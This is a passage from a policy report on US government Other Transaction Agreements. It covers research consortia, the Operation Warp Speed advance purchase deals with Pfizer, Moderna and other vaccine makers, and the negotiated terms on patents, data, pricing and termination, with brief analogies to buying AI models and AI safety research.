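Officials on one OTA reported minor delays because negotiations had to go through the consortium manager, and others said they had less contact with the companies doing the work. Some companies also had trouble getting private loans because the manager, rather than the company, had signed the project award. The Navy's aviation office solved this by keeping the consortium but awarding projects directly to its members.

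DARPA makes little use of consortia. Its officials told GAO that the agency is well known enough to find unusual companies and universities on its own, and has the staff to handle the awards. They would rather spend the consortium manager's share on research. One senior official added that membership dues could keep out the innovative companies that OTAs are supposed to attract.

The argument for a consortium is also weaker once the government knows which company it wants, because it can sign with that company directly and avoid the consortium manager's charge. Officials have already found a supplier by the production stage, and only 2% of the money in the department's production OTAs from June 2019 to September 2021 went through consortia.

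The vaccine awards were closer to that situation than to an open search. Few companies had a promising candidate, and HHS was already funding some of them, so a pool of several hundred members added little. The Army gained mostly from the existing terms and ATI's staff, but its direct vaccine OTA shows it could manage without either. An agency that wants models from a handful of leading AI companies would be in much the same position. One looking for safety research from many small groups would have more use for a consortium, but would probably pay a higher percentage for it.

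The government can also run a consortium itself. The Army does this for a 691-member consortium that works on the defense industrial base. Members pay no dues, and the Army awards projects to them directly. In fiscal 2022, the Army charged government offices that used the consortium $80,000 for a new initiative and $20,000 for a complex change to an existing one. Government management removes any worry about a private firm influencing awards, but the Army needs enough staff of its own to do the work.

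### GAO's 2022 review of planning

By the time of GAO's review, the Defense Department was relying heavily on consortia with little guidance on how to use them. GAO counted $24.3 billion in obligations to 28 consortia in fiscal 2019 through 2021, including about 65% of all prototype OTA dollars. The pandemic explains only part of this, because the share was still 63% without COVID-19 awards. The spending was also concentrated, with ATI-managed consortia receiving $19.1 billion and the Army making 87% of the prototype awards by value.

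Twenty-two of the 28 consortia had started since 2014, and many covered the same subjects. Army officials who bought ordnance through one consortium knew of six other OTAs with consortia in similar fields. Some managers told GAO that this overlap creates competition and can lower their rates. But it also divides the market and forces companies to pay dues to several consortia.

The department had no complete list of its consortia. It had also shared little information on how to structure the agreements, what to pay consortium managers, when to use the managers' cost analysis, or whether to set up a new consortium or use an existing one. Officials mostly asked colleagues instead, which could save money. One team negotiated a lower rate for fiscal 2022 after learning how another military department paid its manager. Air Force officials also learned of a better payment formula by word of mouth,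 and required every firm bidding to manage their space consortium to use it.

GAO made six recommendations, and the department accepted all of them. Two were about reporting how much money each consortium receives. In the others, GAO asked the department to collect and share advice on structuring agreements, paying managers and choosing between new and existing groups, and to maintain a list of consortia with their subjects and contact details. Most would cost little, and they would help an official who has never used a consortium and has only a few days to choose one.

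### BARDA's own consortium

Officials at HHS's preparedness office told GAO in 2021 that working with the Army's medical consortium had made them want to use consortia more. In October 2023, ATI (2023) announced that BARDA had chosen it to manage BARDA's own consortium, the Rapid Response Partnership Vehicle.

*BARDA Industry Day 2023 Innovative Partnering Opportunity for Product Developers*, by the consulting firm BDO, describes the arrangement as a ten-year vehicle modeled on the Medical CBRN Defense Consortium. It reports funding of $10 billion, with the flexibility to increase to $100 billion. These amounts are best read as ceilings, since BARDA still has to find the money for each project.

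The consortium was still active in 2026, although HHS had canceled some vaccine awards in 2025. In July, the diagnostics company Sapphiros (2026) announced a $12.4 million award through the consortium for rapid tests to detect biological threats.

A month earlier, BARDA had used the consortium to respond to an Ebola outbreak. Congolese officials confirmed the outbreak on May 15, and scientists identified the cause as the Bundibugyo virus, for which no vaccine was licensed or in clinical development. On June 11, BARDA asked members for proposals in *Bundibugyo Virus Outbreak Response Vaccines (BundiVx)* (2026), which offered about $75 million for one to three projects lasting up to five years. Companies had three weeks to apply, until July 2, including a six-day extension.

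The procedure is close to the Army's. Only ATI can sign a project award, and a government agreements officer must approve it. The entry rule was stricter than for the wearable devices, because companies had to be members when they submitted proposals. They also needed an account on the submission website, which could take several days to get. An outsider could still have bid, but joining and registering would have used up part of the three weeks.

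BARDA narrowed the field further by accepting only vaccines that use the same technology as the licensed Ebola vaccine. Bidders had to have used that technology to make a vaccine against a related virus, and to have an established relationship with their proposed manufacturer. Few companies could have met those requirements. As with the COVID-19 vaccines, the consortium was useful mainly for its existing terms and administration.

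In October 2026, BARDA awarded IAVI $36 million to develop, manufacture and test a single-dose Bundibugyo vaccine, according to *IAVI Awarded $36 Million From BARDA for Bundibugyo Virus Vaccine Development* (2026). The award matches the subject of the June request, but that alone does not show that it went through the consortium.

The June request was for small quantities, with up to 10,000 doses for an early trial and options for up to 100,000 more. Unless Congress has widened HHS's authority since 2021, BARDA still cannot order production through its consortium and would need a procurement contract or the Army's help to buy 100 million doses.

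## Committing to buy a product before it exists

The 2016 base agreement let the Army sign with vaccine makers quickly, but in July 2020 there was no finished vaccine to buy. The Army's agreements with Pfizer, Novavax and Sanofi that month were advance purchase commitments, in which a buyer promises to buy a stated quantity of a product that does not yet exist or that a regulator has not yet approved.

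A company normally waits for good trial results before paying for large-scale production, because nobody will buy a failed vaccine. Waiting would have left a gap between the results and the first large deliveries. The Department of Defense's *DOD Moderna Contract W911QY20C0100 P00001 9Aug2020* (2020) states that manufacturing had to run in parallel with the trials so that doses would be ready as soon as the results were positive. Either the company or the government therefore had to pay for doses that might be useless.

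### Push and pull funding

Push funding pays a company as it does the work, whatever the outcome, while pull funding pays only for a result, such as a delivered dose of an authorized vaccine. *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations* (D'Souza, Hoyt and colleagues, 2025) attributes the program's success partly to its use of both.

Pull funding tends to attract serious companies, since one with poor prospects has little to gain from it. It also gives them a strong reason to finish the product and make it in quantity. But it is expensive, because the payment has to be large enough to attract the least promising company that the government wants, and the more promising ones collect the same amount. With push funding, the government can examine a company's costs and limit its profit, but it loses the money if the product fails.

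Suppose it costs $500 million to develop a vaccine, and company A has a 25% chance of success. With pull funding alone, A needs a payment of $2 billion to break even, because a quarter of $2 billion is $500 million. Company B has the same costs but a 50% chance. If the government offers both companies $2 billion, B will receive $1 billion on average, $500 million more than its costs.

If the government instead covers 85% of the costs in advance, a share that D'Souza and colleagues suggest as a possibility, each company risks only $75 million, and A breaks even with a success payment of $300 million. B can expect $425 million in push funding and $150 million in pull funding, or $575 million in all. The expected overpayment to B falls from $500 million to $75 million.

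In return, the government accepts a loss of $425 million whenever a company fails. It also has to check the bills, since a company that passes on 85% of its costs has less reason to control them. And it may pay for development twice if the price of each dose already includes that cost.

Warp Speed gave push funding to every vaccine maker except Pfizer. According to GAO's *Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021), the other five received federal money for some development work, such as trials. D'Souza and colleagues count all six advance purchases as pull funding, but that description fits Pfizer's much better than the rest, because the other five could collect production money as they reached milestones, before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorized their vaccines.

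Moderna's awards combined development funding with a commitment to buy doses. In April 2020, HHS awarded the company $430 million for trials and other development work. In August, the Defense Department agreed to pay $12.25 a dose for 100 million doses, plus $3 a dose if the FDA authorized the vaccine by January 31, 2021. The FDA authorized it on December 18, making Moderna eligible for the bonus. With the bonus and the April award included, the first 100 million doses cost at least $19.55 each, almost the same as Pfizer's price of $19.50. The April award also helped pay for the development behind all of Moderna's later doses. But if both vaccines had failed, the government could have lost much of what it had committed to Moderna and nothing on Pfizer.

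Push funding also helped Moderna with its cash flow, through interim payments. Officials told GAO that funding the five companies' development let the government follow their progress in a way it could not with Pfizer. The five let officials into their factories to watch for production problems, but Pfizer's agreement had no provision for this.

### The Pfizer agreement

Pfizer did not want money in advance. Moncef Slaoui, one of the program's two leaders, recalled that the company was willing to take all the financial risk but wanted to be sure of a market if the vaccine worked (WGCU News, 2021).

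The Army provided that market on July 21, 2020, when U.S. Army Contracting Command's *Technical Direction Letter for Medical CRBN Defense Consortium* (2020) directed ATI to sign a project agreement with Pfizer worth up to $1.95 billion. The letter, which has the same title as the one for Partner Therapeutics, set aside another $97,500 for ATI's own costs. Pfizer would make 100 million doses at a fixed price of $19.50 each.

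The government owed nothing until the FDA authorized or approved the vaccine. After that, Pfizer would ship doses as they passed its quality checks and bill ATI each month for the doses shipped. ATI had 30 days to pay. Because the price was per dose, a shortfall in production would reduce the bill.

If the vaccine had failed, Pfizer would have lost what it spent on trials, materials and manufacturing, but it would not have owed a penalty. The two sides described its efforts as "aspirational in nature." They agreed that Pfizer would not be liable if the FDA refused to authorize the vaccine or took longer than expected, or if deliveries were late because of new data, regulatory guidance or manufacturing problems outside its control.

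Pfizer took on the financial risk, but a delay could still harm the public. Pfizer and BioNTech hoped to have an authorized vaccine ready by October 31, but the FDA did not authorize it until December 11. Under the agreement, if authorization came late, the two sides would discuss a new delivery schedule, and the government could extend the agreement by up to 30 days at a time. The government's best protection against a longer delay was its deals with other vaccine makers.

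Pfizer also needed protection from its customer. Once the company had spent heavily on production, the government could have tried to back out or bargain down the price. Several terms made this harder:

- The Army had the full $1.95 billion available when it signed.
- It could not order Pfizer to stop work unless a law, regulation or court order required it.
- It could not withhold payment for delivered doses unless the FDA withdrew its authorization.
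- Pfizer could seek damages in the Court of Federal Claims if the government broke the agreement.

These terms matter because a company will invest its own money only if it trusts the buyer to pay later.

Pfizer's agreement also included an "option" for up to 500 million more doses, in orders of at least 100 million, but Pfizer had to accept each order and agree to its delivery schedule. Moderna's contract gave the government four options, each for 100 million doses at $16.50 a dose, which it could exercise at its own discretion. GAO reported that the Army eventually bought more Pfizer doses through procurement contracts because Pfizer had not yet delivered the first 100 million when negotiations for them began.

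### Mass production as a prototype

The Army called the Pfizer project a "Large Scale Vaccine Manufacturing Demonstration." Pfizer would show that it could make 100 million doses of an unapproved mRNA vaccine under pandemic conditions and distribute them at about -80°C. The project would count as a success once Pfizer had made all the doses and, after FDA authorization, delivered them. Pfizer certified that it was a nontraditional defense contractor.

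Manufacturing was a real problem for Pfizer, which had to bring BioNTech's process to its US plants, find enough raw materials and work out how to ship a frozen vaccine across the country.

But the agreement excluded the trials and the development of the manufacturing process from the prototype project, because Pfizer and BioNTech were paying for them. Pfizer also had to provide plans and reports without federal funding, so the government's money paid only for doses. Since the Army was not paying Pfizer to develop anything new, the case for calling this a prototype depended on the size of the order and the difficulty of filling it.

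### What the government paid for

The table compares the six makers. The amounts come from GAO's figures for mid-March 2021 and combine development and production money where both are known. "At least" marks companies that also had other federal contracts.

| Maker | Money obligated by March 2021 | Doses on order, April 1, 2021 | Doses due by the end of May 2021 | First US authorization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
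| Pfizer/BioNTech | About $6.0 billion | 300 million | 200 million | December 11, 2020 |
| Moderna | $5.3 billion | 300 million | 200 million | December 18, 2020 |
| Johnson & Johnson (Janssen) | $2.1 billion | 100 million | 87 million | February 27, 2021 |
| AstraZeneca/Oxford | At least $1.3 billion | 300 million | No firm date | None |
| Novavax | At least $1.6 billion | 100 million | No firm date | July 2022 |
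| Sanofi/GSK | At least $1.8 billion | 100 million | No firm date | None |

Pfizer's total includes about $2 billion under its OTA and $4 billion in later procurement contracts.

By March 27, 2021, the government had distributed 180.6 million vaccine doses, all from Pfizer, Moderna and Janssen, and health workers had given 147.8 million of them.

The government then bought more from the two companies that had succeeded first. By October 2021, it had ordered 600 million doses from Pfizer and 500 million from Moderna, according to GAO, while its orders from the other four had not changed. Its initial orders from all six had been fairly similar, mostly for 100 million doses each, and it spent most of the later money on vaccines it knew worked. The exception was AstraZeneca, from which the Defense Department ordered another 200 million doses in October 2020, before the company's US trial had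 produced results.

### The case for paying several makers

When HHS announced the Pfizer deal, Secretary Alex Azar said the department was building a portfolio of vaccines to improve the odds of having at least one that was safe and effective by the end of the year (Law360, *Pfizer Inks $1.95B Deal To Provide COVID-19 Vaccine Doses*).

If each of *n* vaccines has the same chance *p* of success, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If each has a 30% chance, the chance of at least one success is 51% with two vaccines (1 − 0.7²) and 88% with six (1 − 0.7⁶).

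How many makers the government should fund also depends on what each one costs and what an earlier vaccine is worth. The six companies' awards from March to November 2020 were worth an estimated $12.8 billion for the first 600 million doses, or about $2.1 billion per company. D'Souza and colleagues cite an estimate that expanding factories before approval would be worth $360 billion, or about $4 billion a day, if it brought vaccines to the US market three months sooner.

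The table combines these figures with the 30% chance, which is an assumption for illustration. It also assumes that one success gains the full three months, and that the government pays in full for every vaccine, including those that fail.

| Makers funded | Chance of at least one success | Expected value | Total cost | Expected value added by the last maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | $108 billion | $2.1 billion | $108 billion |
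| 2 | 51% | $184 billion | $4.3 billion | $76 billion |
| 3 | 66% | $237 billion | $6.4 billion | $53 billion |
| 6 | 88% | $318 billion | $12.8 billion | $18 billion |
| 7 | 92% | $330 billion | $14.9 billion | $13 billion |
| 12 | 99% | $355 billion | $25.6 billion | $2.1 billion |

Each additional maker adds less expected benefit, because it helps only if all the others fail. Even so, a seventh maker would have been worth about six times its cost. On these numbers, the government should have stopped at about 12, where the last maker's expected benefit roughly equals its cost. In a newspaper article that D'Souza and colleagues mention, Athey and colleagues called for going further and spending $70 billion on 15 to 20 vaccines.

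The result does not depend much on the 30% figure. D'Souza and colleagues put the usual success rate at 7%. At that rate, six makers would have had only a 35% chance of producing at least one vaccine, but the expected value would still have been $127 billion. A seventh maker would have added $16 billion, more than in the table, because the first six would have been more likely to all fail.

By the same calculation, a seventh vaccine would have needed at least a 5% chance of success to justify its $2.1 billion cost, because with six other makers it was already likely to be redundant. The argument therefore supports funding some long shots, but not every applicant.

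### Testing the assumptions

The value of an earlier vaccine is the least certain number. D'Souza and colleagues also use a figure of $26 billion for each day of harm avoided, more than six times the $4 billion a day above. The case for six makers holds even at a much lower value than either. At $4 billion a day, the $12.8 billion would pay for itself if a success brought the vaccine forward by about four days, or nine days at the 7% success rate.

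Assuming that the vaccines would succeed or fail independently is a bigger problem, because one cause could have made several fail at once. All six trained the immune system to recognize the same part of the virus, the spike protein. If that had been the wrong target, paying more companies to develop vaccines against it would not have helped.

Suppose there was a 20% chance of a shared problem that would make every vaccine fail. If each maker still had a 30% chance of success overall, its chance would be 37.5% when the shared problem did not occur. The chance of at least one success among the six would then fall from 88% to 75%, and adding more makers could never raise it above 80%.

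Officials reduced this risk by choosing two makers for each of three types of vaccine. In the extreme case where vaccines of the same type always succeed or fail together, this gives three independent attempts and a 66% chance of at least one success, compared with a single attempt and a 30% chance if all six makers used the same type. This is why D'Souza and colleagues argue that a less promising vaccine can sometimes be a better addition if it uses a different technology. In 2020, for example, mRNA vaccines seemed unlikely to succeed.

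The results suggest that vaccines of the same type did not simply succeed or fail together. The FDA authorized both mRNA vaccines early, but it authorized only one of the two viral vector vaccines (Janssen's) and one of the two protein vaccines (Novavax's). It did not authorize AstraZeneca's viral vector vaccine or Sanofi's protein vaccine. Six vaccines are too few to measure the correlation.

The vaccine makers also shared factories. Emergent BioSolutions produced the bulk vaccine for both Janssen and AstraZeneca, and Fuji Diosynth did so for Novavax and Sanofi. A serious problem at one contractor could have delayed two vaccines that appeared independent. Companies also competed for the limited US capacity to fill vials, which drugmakers needed for other medicines too. Beyond its contract price, each additional vaccine therefore took up manufacturing capacity that other vaccines and medicines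 needed.

One successful vaccine might also not have been enough. The first order from Pfizer would have covered only 50 million of the country's roughly 265 million adults, at two doses each. If six vaccines each had an independent 30% chance of success, the probability that at least two would succeed is 58%, compared with 88% for at least one. A second vaccine was also useful if the first had problems. On April 13, 2021, federal health agencies recommended pausing the use of Janssen's vaccine while they reviewed six cases of a rare and severe type of blood clot, but Pfizer and Moderna were still supplying doses.

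### Paying for failures

The government committed at least $3.1 billion to AstraZeneca and Sanofi, whose COVID-19 vaccines never won US authorization. Another $1.6 billion went to Novavax, whose vaccine arrived after most of the demand had passed.

But they had to choose before they knew which vaccines would fail. In early December 2020, the government had ordered more doses from AstraZeneca than from any other maker. Its plan to vaccinate most Americans by summer depended on AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson, according to Fortune's *U.S. plan to vaccinate most Americans by summer* (2020). Slaoui said those two companies could expand production much faster than Pfizer and Moderna. An official who had funded only the apparent favorites could easily have left out one of the vaccines the country ended up using most.

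If each of the six vaccines had a 30% chance of success, about four should have failed, but only two never reached the US market. By funding all six, the government accepted the cost of some failures so that it didn't have to pick the winners in advance.

The $3.1 billion also overstates the loss, because the government could end the agreements early and pay mainly for work already done. Some doses could also be useful abroad, and by September 30, 2021, the government had donated 122.7 million doses from its vaccine purchases to other countries. But the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Government's Role in Domestic and Global COVID-19 Vaccine Supply* noted that the doses on order from the three makers without US authorization no longer had a specified use.

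The portfolio argument justifies paying several makers, but not every order or payment term. The extra 200 million doses from AstraZeneca increased the bet on one vaccine without adding another. An option to buy those doses later would have given the government time to see the US trial results, though officials might defend the order by pointing to the company's ability to expand production quickly.

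The other five companies did not get Pfizer's terms, under which failure would have cost the government nothing. Officials told GAO that the companies came to the negotiations with products at different stages and different abilities to manufacture them. That is a good reason for advance payments to a company such as Moderna, which had never brought a product to market. It is a less convincing reason for advance payments to Sanofi, AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson, which were large enough to finance more of the work themselves. But they might have refused Pfizer's terms or demanded a higher price for taking the risk.

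### What made a dose purchasable

D'Souza and colleagues argue that a program like Warp Speed suits problems that are nationally important and urgent, need unusual coordination, have a well-defined technical goal, and offer companies too little commercial reward. Hoyt, a co-author, makes a similar point in Dartmouth's *Accelerating Innovation Based on Pandemic Lessons* (2024). The Institute for Progress's *How to Reuse the Operation Warp Speed Model* also warns against applying the model to every problem.

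Those conditions help decide whether to start such a program. An advance purchase commitment has the narrower requirement that both sides be able to tell when the government owes money. The Pfizer agreement met it with a definable unit, a regulator to certify that unit and a stated quantity.

The government agreed to pay Pfizer $19.50 per dose, and Pfizer could count the doses as it shipped them. D'Souza and colleagues include removing carbon dioxide from the atmosphere among their suggestions for a similar program. Buyers can pay for removal by the ton, and D'Souza and colleagues give $100 a ton as a well-defined target. An advance commitment for AI safety research would be harder to write because researchers have no comparable unit of safety.

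The FDA decided whether a dose qualified for payment. It is part of HHS, which was helping to pay for the vaccines, so it was not independent of the government. But it was not a party to the agreement, and neither Pfizer nor the Army could declare the vaccine a success on its own. The agreement referred to FDA guidance from January 2017 and June 2020, which had set out the criteria before the two sides signed. Without a trusted certifier, a buyer could reject a good product to avoid paying, or a seller could demand payment for a bad one. A carbon removal program, for example, would need someone to verify that the carbon had actually been removed.

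From the stated quantity, Pfizer knew how much capacity to build and the Army knew how much money to set aside. Officials could estimate the total need from the population size and the expected number of doses per person. They did not need an exact figure at the start, because they could commit firmly to the first 100 million doses and order more later. The option to order more became useful when the need grew. The program's original goal was 300 million doses, but by October 2021, with boosters in use, the government had ordered 1.7 billion for domestic use from the six makers.

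## Negotiating patents, data, prices and exit terms

After the government and a company agree on a product and a price, they must still decide who will own any inventions, what the government may do with the company's data, who pays if something goes wrong and how either side can leave the agreement. The FAR has standard terms for most of these issues, but under an OTA the terms are negotiable, so a company that the government badly needs can ask for much more favorable ones.

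The vaccine makers in the Army's medical consortium started from the 2016 base agreement, in which U.S. Army Contracting Command and the consortium had already set terms for patents, data, liability and termination. But each company could negotiate different terms for its own project, and Pfizer changed most of the base agreement's critical parts. Its July 2020 terms replaced the articles on patents, data, publications, property and export controls, as well as the rules on reporting, financial records, stopping work and termination.

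The table compares both sets of terms with BARDA's *Other Transaction for Advanced Research (OTAR)* (2018), an OTA with Janssen. That agreement covers products against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, not Janssen's COVID-19 vaccine, but it shows what terms a large drug company could get from HHS before the pandemic.

| Term | Army base agreement | Pfizer, 2020 | Janssen and BARDA, 2018 |
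|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the company's inventions | The company | The company | The company |
| March-in rights | Yes, on four grounds | None | Yes, for inventions left unused and for health emergencies |
| Government's use of data it helped pay for | Any government purpose for at least ten years, then unrestricted | Only to carry out the agreement and arrange vaccinations | Its own research in the agreed field |
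| Stopping or leaving early | The Army can pause work for 90 days, or end a project that no longer justifies its cost | No general power to pause work; main termination terms redacted | Either side can leave on 90 days' notice |

### Patents and march-in rights

Under the Bayh-Dole Act's standard terms, a company that invents something with federal money can keep the patent, and the government gets a free license to use the invention for its own purposes. The government can also "march in," or require the company to license the invention to someone else. The act does not apply to OTAs, but the base agreement reproduces much of it.

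A company under the base agreement has to report an invention within four months of the inventor's telling its patent staff. It then has nine months to say if it does not want the patent. If it misses a deadline and does not correct the failure, the government can claim the patent for itself. The government can march in if:

- the company has not taken effective steps to put the invention to practical use
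- the company and its licensees are not reasonably meeting health or safety needs
- they are not meeting requirements for public use
- the company or an exclusive licensee has not followed a rule that favors manufacturing in the United States or Canada

The first ground matters most for drug prices. The base agreement defines practical use to include making an invention's benefits "available to the public on reasonable terms." Some legal scholars and advocates argue that a very high price is not a reasonable term, so the government could march in to lower it. Drug companies generally reject that reading. No federal agency marched in for any reason between the act's passage in 1980 and the pandemic.

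Pfizer removed march-in rights and the Bayh-Dole rule on US manufacturing from its project terms with U.S. Army Contracting Command. Under those terms, Pfizer owns any invention it makes during the work, may keep it as a trade secret and gives the government no license to use it. The stated reason was that the government was not paying for research or development, so neither side expected any inventions.

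Pfizer gave up less by this than it might seem, because the base agreement's patent terms would not have covered most of the vaccine technology anyway. They exclude inventions that a company made before the project or outside it, and Pfizer and BioNTech had developed their vaccine with their own money. But they do cover an invention that a company conceived earlier and first made work during the project. Producing 100 million doses of a new kind of vaccine could have led to such inventions, particularly in manufacturing.

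Janssen kept a march-in clause in its BARDA agreement but narrowed it in three ways. First, the clause covers an invention only if Janssen both conceived it and put it into practice during the program, while the base agreement requires only one or the other. Second, the health and safety ground applies only in a public health emergency that HHS or the World Health Organization has declared, or when the HHS secretary finds a significant potential for one. Third, the definition of practical use omits the phrase about reasonable terms and requires only that the invention be "capable of being utilized." Outside an emergency, the government would therefore have little basis for marching in over price.

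### Data, prices and liability

A patent license may not be enough for another company to copy a vaccine, because that company also needs to know how to make it. Under the base agreement, the government's rights to this kind of information depend on who paid to develop it. The government gets no rights in data that a company developed entirely with private money. If federal money paid for some or all of the work, the government can use the data for its own purposes and share it with outsiders who sign a confidentiality agreement.

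Suppose the Army paid a company to study how to keep a vaccine stable in storage. The Army could give the results to a second company working on a government vaccine, but for at least ten years only the first company could use them commercially. After that, the government could use or release them without restriction. For commercial software, the government instead accepts the seller's ordinary license, so a company offering an AI model through a similar agreement could begin with its own terms.

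Pfizer owns all the data from its project. The government can use the data it receives only as needed to meet its own obligations and arrange vaccinations, so it could not give Pfizer's manufacturing data to another producer. Pfizer also extended the government's duty of confidentiality from seven years to ten, and made it permanent for trade secrets. Janssen's agreement also bars the government from sharing data outside the government without permission. If HHS exercised its march-in rights, however, Janssen would have to hand over the data needed to use the invention within 120 days, with extra support from the government.

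The amount of reporting the government required also differed by company. Novavax had to provide a detailed schedule, its correspondence with the FDA, a final report and any applicable patent reports. Pfizer agreed to provide weekly production updates and copies of its FDA filings, but could mostly choose the formats.

Smaller suppliers could end up with standard terms. Knowledge Ecology International (KEI), a nonprofit that works on intellectual property, compares the clauses in COVID-19 awards in a spreadsheet. According to KEI, the $700,000 contract that BARDA gave 98point6 for smartphone technology in October 2020 used the FAR's general data clause. That clause usually gives the government unlimited rights in data that a company first produces under the contract. 98point6 probably had less bargaining power than Pfizer, but its award was also an ordinary procurement contract, so size alone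 does not explain the difference in terms.

Pfizer ensured that its price of $19.50 a dose would not limit what it charged other agencies or under later contracts. It ruled out "most favored customer" terms, which entitle a buyer to the lowest price the seller gives anyone else. Novavax accepted some price comparison in a separate Army contract for trial doses. The clause in the Department of Defense's *Production of Novavax Matrix-M Adjuvanted Vaccine Against SARS-CoV-2* (2020) covers only US customers and sales, and allows for differences in quantity, place of delivery, formulation and contract terms. Novavax could have used these allowances to justify charging the Army more than another customer.

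Pfizer also barred the government from reselling the doses or using them outside the United States. KEI's list of pandemic agreements, *United States of America*, includes a separate Pfizer contract from July 2021 for vaccine donations.

Vaccine makers were especially worried about lawsuits over side effects. Pfizer's agreement confirmed that the company had immunity under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act, a 2005 law that lets the HHS secretary protect companies from most claims over emergency medical products, except for willful misconduct. Because the protection comes from the law and the secretary's declaration, Moderna could have it under a procurement contract too. A company supplying some other technology would not get it just by signing an OTA.

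The base agreement caps a company's liability to the government at the amount it has received for the project. Neither side owes the other for indirect losses, such as lost profits, unless it caused them through willful misconduct. Pfizer would receive no money until it delivered doses, so even under the standard cap it would have owed nothing if the vaccine had failed completely.

### Did the government give up too much?

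After the government released Pfizer's terms in November 2020, NPR's *Pfizer's Coronavirus Vaccine Supply Contract Excludes Many Taxpayer Protections* (2020) quoted experts who considered the contract's taxpayer protections the narrowest in any Warp Speed contract released by then. James Love, KEI's director, argued that the public could reasonably expect more from a purchase of nearly $2 billion. Robin Feldman, a law professor, said the government was meeting urgent goals while ignoring long-term consequences. She was particularly concerned that Pfizer could keep its manufacturing methods secret indefinitely, making it harder for others to produce cheaper versions or build on the technology.

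Love also pointed out that companies negotiated to narrow or remove march-in rights, even though they say these rights do not cover high prices. He thinks this suggests the companies believe the rights could affect prices. That is a fair inference, but a cautious lawyer might remove a clause just to avoid an argument about what it means.

An HHS spokesperson told NPR that the government was buying finished doses and had no claim to intellectual property it had not paid for. Love replied that if Pfizer was paying for all the inventions, it did not need a clause giving it ownership of them. HHS said the clause covered the unlikely case that Pfizer invented something during the work.

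HHS also said it was "not aware of any previous U.S. government funding" behind the intellectual property that the two companies used. That turned out to be incomplete, because NIH scientists had helped invent the stabilized spike protein that the vaccine uses. In December 2024, BioNTech disclosed that it would pay NIH $791.5 million to settle a royalty dispute. This supports the critics' point that public research contributed to the vaccine, but NIH collected the money through a patent license and didn't need any rights under Pfizer's OTA.

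Later prices offer some support to both sides. The government bought the next 200 million doses under procurement contracts for about $20 each, so Pfizer did not at first use its freedom to raise the price sharply. But in June 2022, HHS agreed to pay $3.2 billion for 105 million doses, or about $30.50 each. The 2022 order was for an updated vaccine, so the two prices are not directly comparable. A most-favored-customer clause would have helped only if Pfizer was charging another buyer less.

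The main defense of the terms is that a company with its own technology and money would have refused standard ones. Some evidence supports this. GAO has found that fear of losing intellectual property keeps some firms away from federal work. Pfizer had already turned down development funding, and it could have sold its vaccine to other governments.

Moderna had its own mRNA technology but still signed procurement contracts. It had never brought a product to market and needed federal money, so it was less able to refuse. Pfizer signed one too, in December 2020, after the FDA had authorized its vaccine. By then it was selling a finished product, so the contract put fewer future inventions at risk.

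The government did not insist on standard terms in July 2020, so nobody can know whether Pfizer would have refused the deal over them. The case for giving up march-in rights is fairly strong, since the government was not funding the research and the rights would have covered little of the technology. Giving up every license to inventions made during the project is harder to defend. Even a narrow right to use those inventions in a declared emergency, like the one in Janssen's agreement, would have protected the public if Pfizer had been unable to make enough vaccine.

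### Changing the work

Medical research rarely goes to plan, so an agreement also needs rules for changing course. One method is to pay by milestone. Under the base agreement, the two sides agree in advance on a payment for each milestone, and the Army approves the payment when the company reaches that milestone. If the research shows that the plan should change, the two sides can agree to revise the schedule of milestones and payments.

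Janssen's agreement instead reimbursed the company each quarter for its expenses and required it to cover a share of the total cost. The agreement had an initial period of 21 months, with options to extend it to the end of 2024. At each option, BARDA could stop without cancelling the agreement, and Janssen could also decline to continue.

The same agreement also lets BARDA and Janssen change which products they are developing. They set up a joint oversight committee on which they have equal votes. When a new drug, device or vaccine looks promising, the company prepares a plan, scope and budget, and the committee decides whether to include it. If it does, officials modify the agreement instead of negotiating a new one. An ordinary contract to develop one particular drug would be much harder to redirect, because a different drug would usually fall outside its scope.

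BARDA estimated that its 2017 OTA with Regeneron saved up to nine months by letting the agency replace a failing project with a better one. The dates of changes to existing agreements show how early officials could begin. KEI lists a modification to the Regeneron agreement dated January 31, 2020, the day HHS declared a public health emergency, and an amendment to Janssen's 2017 vaccine OTA dated February 11.

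The drawback of this flexibility is that a new project can enter an old agreement without competition from other companies. The joint committee reduces the risk of a bad choice, but the company that would receive the money holds half the votes.

Officials could move a project to another agency or legal form as it progressed from research to supply, but each move meant drafting and negotiating again. BARDA signed an OTA with AstraZeneca on May 20, 2020, and modified it in July. HHS's authority did not extend to production, however, and on October 28 the Army replaced BARDA's agreement with its own OTA. HHS's *Letter Contract*, a released Army document, is an ordinary supply contract for the same vaccine.

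Novavax's award changed repeatedly. In July 2020, Novavax announced $1.6 billion in funding under an award that the Army had issued before settling all the terms. U.S. Army Contracting Command issued the settled version on December 21. The vaccine then took much longer than planned, and on January 31, 2022, the day the work was due to end, Novavax's *Modification No. 13 to Project Agreement No. 01* (2022) gave the company another 23 months but no more money.

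In July 2022, when the FDA authorized Novavax's vaccine, HHS announced that it had secured 3.2 million doses. The original order was for 100 million. *Modification No. 21 to Project Agreement No. 01* (2024) revised the statement of work again in February 2024. By then the agreement had been modified at least 21 times in 43 months, or about once every two months.

These changes kept a useful vaccine project going after most of the demand had gone. They also made it hard to hold Novavax to its original promise, because the deadline and the work kept changing. Procurement contracts can change too. The Army cut one item in Novavax's separate contract for trial doses from $60 million to about $45.7 million (Novavax, 2020).

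### Ending an agreement

Under the base agreement, the Army can end a project if it reasonably determines that the results will not justify the resources. The company must then stop work, cancel its orders and, if the Army asks, hand over finished and unfinished materials. The two sides negotiate a fair payment for the work already done. The company can also recover unavoidable costs, such as an order it could not cancel, but not costs it took on because it expected the project to end.

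The Army can also pause work for 90 days. After that, it must let the work resume or end it, unless both sides agree to a longer pause. If the pause raised the company's costs or delayed its work, the company has 30 days after the pause ends to ask for an adjustment.

Janssen's agreement is easier to leave. Either side can end it with 90 days' notice, without showing that the project has failed, once the oversight committee has discussed the matter. If BARDA ends the agreement, it owes nothing for work after the end date, except for commitments that Janssen cannot cancel. These terms suit research, where a drug may turn out not to work, but they give the company little assurance that the government will still be paying a year later.

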